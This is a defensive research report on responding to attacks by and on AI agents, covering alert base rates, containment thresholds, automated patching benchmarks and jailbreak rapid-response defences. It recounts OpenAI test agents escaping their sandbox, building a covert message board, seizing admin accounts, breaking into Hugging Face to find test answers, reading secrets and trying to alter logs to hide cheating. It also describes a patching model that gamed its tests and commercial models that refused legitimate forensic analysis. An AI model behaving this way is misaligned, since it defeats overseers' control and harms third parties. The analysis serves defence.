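| Break-in to alert | 19 minutes | 190 | 16 minutes | 160 |
| Alert to first human step | 19 hours, until the response began | 11,400 | 7 hours 21 minutes, until a volunteer looked | 4,410 |
| First human step to containment | 9 hours | 5,400 | 20 hours 20 minutes | 12,200 |
| Total | 28 hours 19 minutes | 16,990 | 27 hours 57 minutes | 16,770 |

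The rate is an assumption, but the total is plausible for an automated intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the July attack on its systems.

On either reading, about 99% of the calls came after the alert. Instant detection would have prevented only 190 of the 16,990 calls. If the response had begun one hour after the alert and containment had still taken nine hours, the agent would have made 6,190 calls, 64% fewer. If software had cut off the Zammad server one minute after the alert, and this had been enough to stop the attacker, the agent would have made 200 calls.

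But some calls do more harm than others. The attacker controlled the server within seconds and could have copied a lot of data in the 16 minutes before the alert. At this rate, the three-minute export from Cloudflare would take only about 30 calls. Segmentation protected DIVD during the long delay by helping to keep the attacker out of deeper parts of the network. The known losses included volunteers' email addresses and possibly other contact details.

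DIVD is also unusual in that many of its responders are volunteers. A bank with a night shift should open an alert much sooner. Responding faster to alerts would not have helped the security company Barracuda, because nobody there noticed anything in time. Barracuda had given an AI supplier an access key to its cloud and never withdrawn it. After someone hacked the supplier, an attacker first used the key on 1 November and within a day had reached Barracuda's source code and servers. An employee noticed something odd only on 4 November, when the attack was over, Welingelichte Kringen reports.

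### When the agent is the victim

In most of these cases, AI agents attacked ordinary computers. A company may have less time when an attacker takes control of the company's own agent, since the agent's next action may be the harmful one. No team can respond fast enough to stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds, so only limits set beforehand can help.

A compromised agent does not always cause harm at once. A thief may explore for days before the main theft, as happened at Cloudflare, and poisoned memory can lie dormant. In these cases, detecting the compromise during the quiet period helps far more than responding a few seconds faster once the harm begins.

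Owners also have an advantage over DIVD, whose team had to find an intruder moving through its network. An owner usually knows where its agent runs and has one place from which to suspend it or withdraw its tools. Containment should therefore take minutes rather than hours if nobody has copied the agent's credentials. It can take much longer if someone has. In the Drift theft, Salesloft was still shutting things down 16 days after it first revoked tokens.

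### What this means for the three positions

The evidence on speed strongly supports automating the steps from alert to containment, but it gives less support to automating repair. At DIVD, a repair pipeline would have had to discover two unknown flaws in another organisation's software, and ten days after the break-in Zammad still had no fix for either. Cutting off the server did not require finding those flaws. The case for automated repair is stronger when a vendor has already published a patch and attackers start using the flaw within minutes. Even then, the software would be installing a patch that people had written and tested, which is easier than creating one.

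The evidence best supports containing the attack before repairing the flaw, provided software takes the first step. A plan that waits for a person to contain the attack would have failed at DIVD much as the real response did. Once containment holds, a slower repair gives the attacker nothing more on that system, but other systems with the same flaw still need a patch or a temporary block quickly.

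The harm from waiting for human approval depends on which action is delayed. If a person must approve containment, the attacking agent makes another 100 calls when that person answers in ten minutes, and 4,410 when they are asleep for seven hours and 21 minutes. Tim Burke, who runs the IT-services company Quest Technology Management, told Infosecurity Magazine that organisations should decide in advance who has the authority to isolate systems and restrict accounts. An organisation that will not give software any of that authority needs someone awake at all hours who can act on an alert within minutes.

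## Whether alerts are reliable enough to trigger action

To contain an attack within a minute, software has to act on an alert before anyone has checked it. If the alert is wrong, the software stops an agent that was working properly. Whether such a fast response is worthwhile depends on how often alerts are right, and on how much harm it prevents when they are right compared with the harm it causes when they are wrong.

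### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day and attackers compromise ten of those sessions. A detector that catches 95% of compromised sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise an average of 9.5 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day. Only about 0.9% of its alerts would be true.

| False positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
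|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 9.5 | 1 | 90% |

The base rate is the share of sessions that attackers compromise, here one in 10,000. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this reasoning to network security and concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms is the main limit on a detector's performance. In this example, a detector that caught every compromised session but kept the 1% false positive rate would raise the share of true alerts only from 0.9% to 1%.

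People could not check this many alerts. At 30 minutes each, checking the day's roughly 1,009 alerts would take 63 analysts a full eight-hour shift. If the false positive rate were 0.01%, there would be few enough alerts to check in about ten hours of work.

It is also hard to show that a detector is this accurate. AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks, but a team would need about 30,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate was below 0.01%. Those sessions would also have to resemble the company's real work.

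The base rate can change within hours. If a malicious web page starts to spread and the number of compromised sessions rises from ten to 1,000 a day, the detector with a 1% false positive rate raises 950 true alerts and 990 false ones. The share of true alerts rises to 49%, even though the detector hasn't changed. A newly confirmed attack is therefore a good reason for software to give similar alerts more weight for a while.

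### When to act without review

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is true, *D* the damage avoided by acting immediately on a true alert, and *C* the cost of acting on a false one. Acting brings an expected benefit of *pD* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile when the benefit is larger:

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *D*) > *C*, so software should act without review when

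*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

Suppose immediate action avoids damage of 50 units. The following costs are invented, but they show how much the threshold depends on the action.

| Action | Cost if the alert is false | Probability needed | Justified at 0.9%? | Justified at 49%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one session | 1 | 2% | No | Yes |
| Withdraw a tool from every copy | 10 | 17% | No | Yes |
| Stop every agent | 50 | 50% | No | No |

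With the more accurate detector, pausing a session after every alert prevents 475 units of damage a day (9.5 true alerts at 50 units each) and causes 10 units through mistaken pauses. Stopping every agent after every alert prevents the same 475 units but causes 500. With the less accurate detector, even pausing single sessions does more harm than good, because about 1,000 mistaken pauses cause twice as much damage as the correct ones prevent.

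The rule assumes that every action avoids the same damage, which is rarely true. If an attack is spreading between copies of an agent and stopping them all would avoid 500 units of damage instead of 50, the threshold falls from 50% to 9%. Pausing the session avoids no damage from a stolen token, so no probability justifies it. *D* also has to be net of the disruption a correct response causes, since customers lose service even when the attack is real.

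The rule also doesn't account for learning more before taking a bigger step. If software starts with a pause and then compares logs, a step that was not justified at 49% may be justified a few minutes later at 90%.

Harms also don't simply add up. Customers may barely notice one mistaken pause, but an owner who sees hundreds a day will probably switch the detector off. On the other hand, a company that could not survive losing its customer database might reasonably act on alerts that fall below the threshold, because an average treats ruin as just a large loss.

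The hardest part is knowing *p*, the probability that an alert is true. A detector's score of 0.9 means a 90% probability only if about nine in ten past alerts with that score turned out to be true. Past results may mislead if attackers set off false alarms on purpose.

### Signals worth acting on

Requiring two detectors to agree can make alerts more reliable. Suppose one session in 10,000 is compromised, and one detector looks for unusually large searches of customer records while another looks for email to unfamiliar addresses. Each catches 95% of compromised sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, both flag 90% of compromised sessions but only 0.01% of harmless ones. About 47% of the combined alerts are then true, compared with 0.9% for either detector alone. But real errors are seldom fully independent. For example, a new monthly report that pulls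 many customer records and goes to a new accountant would set off both detectors.

Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, separates signals that should raise an alert from those that only add context. It recommends alerting when a program that processes outside data unexpectedly starts a command shell or downloader, when a program collects credentials, when someone uses those credentials in an unusual way, and when an unfamiliar program connects to an unusual destination. It would keep these alerts on even for approved agents, since an attacker can take one over.

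Other signs suggest that an AI agent is behind an attack. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, responders noticed that the attacker repeated commands that had already worked and followed skilled moves with malformed ones. Elastic advises teams to use such signs to interpret other alerts, but not to block activity because of them alone. A company's own agents also repeat themselves and make mistakes, so blocking this behaviour would probably stop a lot of legitimate work. Elastic replayed the break-in through its software with mock data, but it gives no detection or false positive rates and does not claim to catch agents built to evade its rules.

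Decoys can provide much stronger evidence. A team might plant a fake password in a file that no agent needs to open, then raise an alert if anyone tries it. In a commentary for SANS, a security-training organisation, Rob Lee recommends using decoys widely because attacking agents can't easily tell them from real credentials and systems. Suppose decoys catch only 30% of compromised sessions but wrongly flag just one harmless session in a million. Across the company's 100,000 daily sessions, they would raise about three true alerts a day and one false alert every ten days. About 97% of the alerts would be true, enough to justify even stopping every agent in the example above. The other 70% of compromised sessions would still need a different detector.

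### OpenAI's missed chances

OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI described the attack in a technical report in August 2026. The company had been running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the models in an isolated environment meant to keep them off the public internet. They could still get software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. Most of the harmful activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

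In May, during training, agents began leaving each other notes in Artifactory. The notes grew into a message board where they exchanged requests and information. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not describe any response, and the agents continued.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

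The agents kept their access for another week, until the volume of their activity made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised user account and plugins that could run commands. They took the service offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. That day and the next, OpenAI removed a shared credential from new research tasks, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and restricted the requests agents could make. It also reported the vulnerability to JFrog, Artifactory's developer.

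The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Just before 13:00, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through it but failed each time. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, an agent reached the public internet again. By that afternoon the agents also had a new message board.

The repair had closed the flaw that agents exploited in June, but the agents found a different one that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. OpenAI had also trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access existed, and the July repair did not change what the model had learned. Responders had found the board in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know it existed or understand why the agents' cooperation mattered. Anyone checking only whether the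 old attack still worked would have concluded from the three failed attempts on 6 July that the repair had succeeded.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

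OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about unusual activity involving the accounts that Artifactory used. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In between, at 14:43, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors that might have helped an attacker interfere with the telemetry. An agent solved the test's actual task at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began.

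On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, which suggested that the companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely, cut off outside access for its research tasks, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and later removed Artifactory from the research environment. On 23 July, it reported that it had shut down everything running on the research model's family, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

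### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security telemetry. The company says that correlating those signals revealed the compromise. The intruder had entered early on Saturday 11 July and remained active until Monday afternoon, by which time the security team had cut its network access.

Accounts differ on what went wrong over that weekend. *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work*, from the threat intelligence vendor Recorded Future, reports that the AI system connected the signals but that the result was not rated critical enough to wake the response team in time. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the signals were not connected while the attack was under way. Both draw on Hugging Face's later timeline, and both say the alert's priority was too low.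 Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That change fits Recorded Future's account better, because faster paging would not help if no system had recognised the signal as serious.

Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and find out what the intruder had done. It first tried leading commercial models, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The company says this let it finish in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the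 stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

The refusals came when every hour mattered, because responders could not replace a stolen credential until they knew the attacker had it. Lee advises teams to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident. He discloses that he co-wrote the post-mortem he was recommending, but the advice does not depend on his account, since Hugging Face drew the same lesson. Hugging Face also said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

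Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to a long excerpt posted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the intruder took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days and spent roughly two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. Most of the actions failed, and the successful ones were hard to pick out among them. noze counts 7,677 actions on the busiest day, or one every 11 seconds.

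Much of this record came from the attacking agents' own logs. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of these logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a base, and matched them with its own. Most victims will not have the attacker's logs. The agents had also disguised the data they sent out, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators could read the rest only after they worked out the encoding.

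Even with these records, Hugging Face could not always tell what was dangerous. According to Lee, the agents had left behind, in many places, test code that looked just like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. The company therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. It found that the only customer content the intruder had accessed was a set of test solutions in five datasets.

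### Detecting, escalating and understanding

Defenders fail to detect an attack when their tools don't flag it and their staff don't notice it. They fail to escalate it when a tool or staff member detects it but nobody with the power to stop it treats it as urgent. They fail to understand it when they respond but misjudge its cause or extent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* makes part of this distinction, reporting that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

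| Episode | What the defenders knew | Main failure | Automation that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late May | Agents had a message board and forbidden internet access | Escalation | Pause any run that reaches the internet without permission |
| OpenAI, 27 June | An ExploitGym run was moving through the network | Escalation | Pause the run unless someone shows it is safe |
| OpenAI, 5–7 July | Agents had taken over Artifactory | Understanding | Search the saved notes and logs; attack the rebuilt service before reopening it |
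| OpenAI, 8–19 July | Nothing, until the alert on 19 July | Detection | Monitor outside connections and the agents' reasoning |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Several tools had detected unusual activity | Escalation | Page a responder; isolate the affected server |
| Hugging Face, after containment | The logs contained thousands of events, some of them encoded | Understanding, at first | Analysis by language models, which Hugging Face used |

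A more sensitive detector would not have helped in the episodes that failed on escalation, and it might have made them worse by adding alerts for people to sort through. Much of what went wrong came from the delay between the first evidence and a judgement firm enough to act on, which Recorded Future calls "time to conviction". OpenAI's staff saw the forbidden access in late May, 54 days before responders shut the tests down.

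The alert of 27 June shows why a base rate can mislead. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan things, so scanning alone was weak evidence that anything had gone wrong. The on-call staff may have reasoned this way, though OpenAI does not give their reasons. The threshold rule still favours pausing the test, because a pause does little harm compared with letting agents loose on outside networks. If pausing did 1 unit of harm and avoided 50, a 2% chance of real danger would have been enough to justify it. The staff also had evidence besides the scan, since they already knew the agents were using Artifactory to move through the network.

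An automatic pause would have been easiest to justify in May. An agent without internet permission should never reach the internet, so an alert for this would produce few false positives. The software would need an accurate list of permissions, since OpenAI allowed some research tasks limited web access. With that list, nobody would have had to recognise the message board or guess the agents' plans.

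At Hugging Face, too, an early automatic step could have prevented much of the intrusion. OpenAI's timeline shows that the agents went from running code on one server to administrator-level control across several clusters (groups of linked servers) in under 13 hours. Cutting off the first server would have interrupted some dataset processing, but Hugging Face could have easily reversed it. Recorded Future, which sells a product for this, recommends automation in cases like this one, where delay is harmful and the effects of a mistake are limited or reversible.

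Automation would have helped less with understanding what had happened. Language models can read thousands of events quickly, and a search of Artifactory's saved notes in early July might have shown OpenAI's leaders how closely the agents were cooperating. But someone still had to ask whether the repair removed the agents' ability to get out or only the route they had used. OpenAI could have kept the evaluations paused until it knew. Instead it restarted them within two days, much as Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift before anyone knew how the attacker had got in.

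### OpenAI's promises on monitoring

In its August report, OpenAI said it was expanding a system that monitors models' written reasoning and tool calls for signs of problems such as deception, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. The company previously focused this monitoring on the coding agents its staff use, but has extended it to training and evaluation runs for its most capable models. It aims to cover every task in which a model has access to tools.

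OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. CyberScoop reports that the work will pause automatically if problems are unresolved, but OpenAI says staff are responsible for pausing it. OpenAI was still building a system to shut down evaluations when nobody answers a page.

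Under this policy, staff need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. If both 30-minute periods run their full length, an agent has an hour before the pause, enough for about 320 actions at the pace of the busiest day in July. On 19 July, however, a pause within an hour of the alert would have come well before agents read the 956 secrets.

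OpenAI also promised decoys, more sensors on its machines, and tools that let responders halt every evaluation of a given type across the company. It plans to define which kinds of model behaviour require escalation, and to decide in advance who may pause work, isolate systems and approve their return to service. These plans address the failures of May and June more directly than a better detector would.

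OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That would have been at least nine days before the alert of 19 July. In preliminary experiments, a separate program that has a second model review risky tool calls before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session OpenAI tested. OpenAI also found that agents had sometimes tried to alter their message logs to hide cheating, but none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read.

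These results are encouraging, but OpenAI tested its monitoring retrospectively, on an attack it had already studied, and acknowledges that hindsight helped it find this kind of behaviour. A monitor that detects July's attack may not detect the next one, and OpenAI gives no false positive rate for either system. That rate will largely determine whether the 30-minute limits are workable. If the monitor checks a million sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, staff will need 500 hours to examine the 1,000 false alerts at 30 minutes each.

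Better prevention makes alerts harder to act on, because a smaller share of them are true. OpenAI found that giving the models the instructions and supporting software from its public products could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure during the test. If a similar improvement cut the ten daily compromises in the earlier example to one every ten days, there would be far less harm, but only about 0.9% of alerts would be true, even with a false positive rate of 0.01%. Staff who had seen a hundred false alarms in a row would still have to take the next alert seriously.

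## Whether automatically produced fixes work and last

After containing a real attack, a team still has to repair whatever allowed it. If the repair is wrong, the problem returns by a slightly different route once the team restores the agent's access, as happened at OpenAI within two days of the July repair. Software can now write a fix in minutes, but finding out whether the fix works usually takes much longer.

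A software patch is easier to test than a behaviour fix. Code usually does the same thing each time it receives the same input, so a team can replay an attack on the patched program and see whether it still succeeds. A behaviour fix must hold against an attacker who can reword the same request indefinitely.

### How software writes and checks a patch

Suppose an agent uses a program to read PDF files, and the program sets aside one byte of memory for each character in a document's title. An accented letter takes two bytes, so a title of 200 accented letters writes 200 bytes into neighbouring memory. An attacker who controls those bytes may be able to run commands on the machine.

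An automated system begins by reproducing the fault. It runs the program on the attacker's file with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program at the first illegal use of memory and reports where it happened. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark for patches written by language models, divides the rest of the work into locating the flaw, writing the change and validating it. Locating the flaw can be hard because the program may crash far from the mistake. For example, it may crash where it copies a title when the mistake is in the code that measured the title's length.

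A poor patch might cut off whatever part of the title doesn't fit. That would stop the attack, and English titles would still be correct. But titles with accented letters would lose their endings, and if the program measures authors' names in the same way, an attacker could use the author field instead. The correct patch measures length in bytes, but both patches would pass several checks.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
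|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the program | The new code compiles | Anything the code does wrong when it runs |
| Rerun the exploit | The attacker's file no longer works | The same flaw in the author field |
| Run the project's own tests | Behaviour that developers wrote tests for still works | Damage to accented titles, if no test contains one |
| Try variants of the exploit | Similar files also fail | Routes that the search did not reach |
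| Compare the old and new versions on harmless files | Ordinary results are unchanged | Kinds of file missing from the sample |
| Expert review | A person thinks the change repairs the cause | Errors that a hurried reader overlooks |
| Staged rollout | The first group of machines keeps working | A remaining hole that nobody has attacked yet |

*ContraFix* (2026) describes a system that combines the first four checks. Each patch must build, stop the original exploit and any available variants that cause the same crash, and pass regression tests, which check that existing functions still work. If a patch fails, the system undoes the edits and gives the model the failed change and the error messages to try again. Repeated attempts make success more likely, but they also give bad patches more chances to pass the checks. If each wrong patch had a 10% chance of passing, there would be a 65% chance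 that at least one of ten wrong patches would pass.

Variants often come from fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it breaks. Meta's AutoPatchBench benchmark (2025) uses both fuzzing and differential testing, which compares a patched program with a reference version. *PatchBench* (2026), a set of 213 patching tasks from 32 projects, warns that AutoPatchBench's comparison can reject good patches because it looks at values inside functions, and two correct programs can reach the same result through different intermediate values. *PatchBench* instead compares final outputs on many harmless inputs.

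A patch can pass exploit replay, the project's tests and fuzzing but still leave the flaw reachable by another path, according to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026). An expert who works out the flaw's cause can usually tell whether it is still reachable, but there are too many vulnerabilities for experts to review every patch this way.

The system doing the repair can also cheat. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a training run in which a model had to make a program pass all its tests and learned to end the program before the tests ran. The tests therefore need to run where the patching agent cannot change them, and a test that didn't finish must count as a failure.

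### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, was the largest competition for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities by themselves. In the final, in August 2025, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help on 53 challenges based on real open-source software. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit. The organisers planted 63 flaws. Most were new flaws modelled on old vulnerabilities, so that models could not recall the fixes. Patches earned three times as many points as proofs that a flaw existed, and late submissions earned less.

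Teams in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They patched 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found, taking 45 minutes per patch on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and patched 25%.

DARPA also reports an average cost of about $152 per task. This is not the average cost of a patch, because Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task could be any successful submission, including a proof that a flaw exists or a correct verdict on someone else's bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched, but that money also paid for finding the flaws, and several teams often worked on the same one.

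The systems also found real flaws. DARPA counted 18 and said the teams supplied 11 patches, all for Java programs according to the presentation. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. Their count is probably more accurate because they had the complete competition database and more time, but they don't explain the difference.

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of its lead to its system still working after the second- and third-placed systems had stopped. The share of correct patches was 83.8% for Team Atlanta, 79.2% for Trail of Bits and 31.7% for third-placed Theori. A company that installed Theori's patches without review would have installed about two bad patches for every good one, although most of the bad ones came in bursts on one or two challenges.

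The team Shellphish reached 100% accuracy, partly by fuzzing each patched program for five minutes before submitting. Zhang and colleagues caution that the particular flaws the team patched may also have helped. The more accurate systems generally tested patches against several exploits, fuzzed the patched program or had a language model review the change.

### Patches that pass their tests but are wrong

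To find out how hard the planted flaws were, Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler agents a working exploit and a crash report for each of the 63 flaws. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but two reviewers who read the patches found correct ones for only 33. An agent specialised in security passed the checks for 57 flaws but correctly fixed only 31. Running the models cost $341 in total, and the review took two person-weeks.

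Some of the wrong patches treated only a symptom, such as by limiting the number of repetitions in an endless loop without fixing the loop. Others blocked the route to the bug shown in the crash report but left another open. One patch was meant to stop a malicious archive from writing files outside its folder, but it also rewrote the links inside harmless archives. Another removed a line that released memory, so the program's memory use gradually grew.

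Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* repeated this test with newer agents. The best agent correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws, up from 33. About 80% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were correct, up from 62%. Team Atlanta ran each agent only once. DARPA had promised to publish the challenges after the final, so some of the improvement could come from models trained on them.

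*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) compares patches by three generations of Anthropic's Claude for 112 vulnerabilities. It checks each patch against the exploit and against the test that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. For Claude Opus 4.7, the reported percentages imply that 101 patches stopped the exploit, but 33 of those failed the developers' test. A patch can fail that test and still be secure, for example if it rejects a bad file that the developers' fix would repair. A team that only reran the exploit would have measured a 90% success rate, compared with about 61% if it had also run the developers' test. The gap between the two rates barely narrowed over the three generations, from 33.9 percentage points to 29.5.

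Neither measure involves an attacker who responds to the patch. *P2Patch* (2026) adds one by treating each accepted patch as a new target. In tests on 101 known vulnerabilities, an attacking program got around an accepted patch in 41% of runs. The system turns each successful attack into a test that the next patch must pass. This raised coverage on one set of security checks, which the repair system had not seen, from 78% to 85%, and on another from 42% to 63%.

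Automated fixes work less often when the flaws are harder and the patching system is given wrong information about the cause. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gave models guidance that was sometimes wrong. On average, 26% of their patches fixed the flaw without creating a security problem or wrongly changing the application. According to eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, 49.3% left at least one way to exploit the flaw, 20.1% fixed it but changed how the application behaved, and 2.2% introduced a new vulnerability.

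Accurate guidance raised the success rate to 65.0%, while wrong guidance lowered it to 15.2%, well below the rate with no guidance. This is a serious problem for a pipeline that diagnoses an attack and passes the diagnosis to a patch writer. When the diagnosis is doubtful, the patch writer would probably do better with only the logs and the exploit.

Ordinary tests are a particularly poor guide to whether a patch is secure, because preserving a program's functions is much easier than securing it. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) evaluated 319 model-written patches for Java programs and found 24.8% fully correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, the patches averaged 0.25 for security and 0.83 for keeping the program working, a measure on which a patch that changed nothing would score 1.

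### CodeMender and the maintainers

Google DeepMind's CodeMender is an AI agent that patches software. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, reported that it had contributed 72 security fixes in six months to open-source projects, one of which had 4.5 million lines of code. CodeMender uses a debugger, fuzzing and differential testing, and a second language model compares the old code with the new to look for unintended changes. In one case, the crash report pointed to a memory overflow, but CodeMender traced the cause to the way the program tracked nested XML elements.

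Researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project's maintainers. Popa and Flynn do not say how many patches the researchers or the maintainers rejected, so the 72 fixes show that CodeMender can produce patches that maintainers accept, but not how often it does.

CodeMender can also rewrite code to remove a whole class of flaw. Google used it to add annotations to parts of libwebp, an image library, so that the compiler inserts a check wherever the code might read or write past the end of a block of memory. Attackers had used an overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones, and Popa and Flynn say these checks would have made that flaw unexploitable. A fix like this should last longer than a patch for one overflow, because it also covers overflows in the annotated code that nobody has found yet.

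In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service for fuzzing open-source projects. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory flaw in a C or C++ program, CodeMender looks for the cause and writes a patch. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), Google then checks that the patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's functional tests. Google engineers also review each patch, although Google describes this review as temporary while the service is in beta.

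Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many maintainers have received AI-generated patches that took more work to review than they were worth. Google therefore sends nothing to projects that prohibit AI-written code, and lets others opt out. Kilian and Ingram give no acceptance rate. After the AI Cyber Challenge final, DARPA paid the teams to work with the maintainers of important software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026. This is the best figure for the teams, but the number of patches accepted may be much lower.

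Google now offers CodeMender to companies as a managed service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* says language models check that a fix preserves existing functions, and the customer's developers then review, approve and apply it. The most prominent automated patching system therefore still relies on people to approve and apply its patches.

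Customers seem to want automated repairs to be checked. In TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, the product chief of the security vendor Mondoo writes that most security professionals he talks to worry about what happens when an automated repair goes wrong. He wants a repair agent to scan the system again afterwards to confirm that the flaw is gone. A clean scan, like a failed exploit, shows only that one method no longer detects the flaw.

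### Why prompt injection has no single patch

A developer can permanently fix the flawed invoice connector by making the database treat whatever is in the invoice field as data. A language model has no equivalent setting. It receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and has to infer from the meaning which instructions to follow. It can't ignore every instruction on a page, because a user may ask an agent to install a program by following the steps on its developer's website.

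OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely to ever be fully solved. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that experts call such risks "a feature not a bug", since an agent is useful because it acts on what it reads.

A team can still learn from each attack. The quickest response is a rule that blocks certain text or, as in AIR, certain planned actions. A team can also add the attack and many variations of it to the training data of a classifier that screens what the agent reads, or retrain the agent's model to carry on with the user's task despite such an attack. Retraining the agent's model takes longest and needs the most testing, because it can change the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks.

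### Rapid Response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how well developers can use a few observed attacks to protect a model against later ones. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce material its developer has forbidden. Attackers kept breaking newly announced defences within hours, so Peng and colleagues proposed watching for new jailbreaks and quickly blocking the whole family each one belonged to.

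Peng and colleagues chose six families of jailbreak and gave the defence only a few successful examples of each. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variations per family, a step they call proliferation. The defence learned from these variations and from harmless prompts. They tested it on new attacks from the same families and on altered versions that they had held back. The tests used three language models, each behind a classifier that screened incoming prompts.

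Retraining the classifier worked best of the five methods tested. Given one example from each attack family, it cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of altered attacks by 93.6%. Filters that matched text patterns also did well against familiar attacks, but lost much more of their effectiveness when the attacks changed. A team that tests a text filter by replaying logged attacks could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

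All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts, though the retrained classifier added very few refusals. Peng and colleagues set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. They also trained it on harmless prompts from the same collection they used to measure refusals, which they acknowledge partly explains the good result. A company whose customers write differently might see more wrongful refusals.

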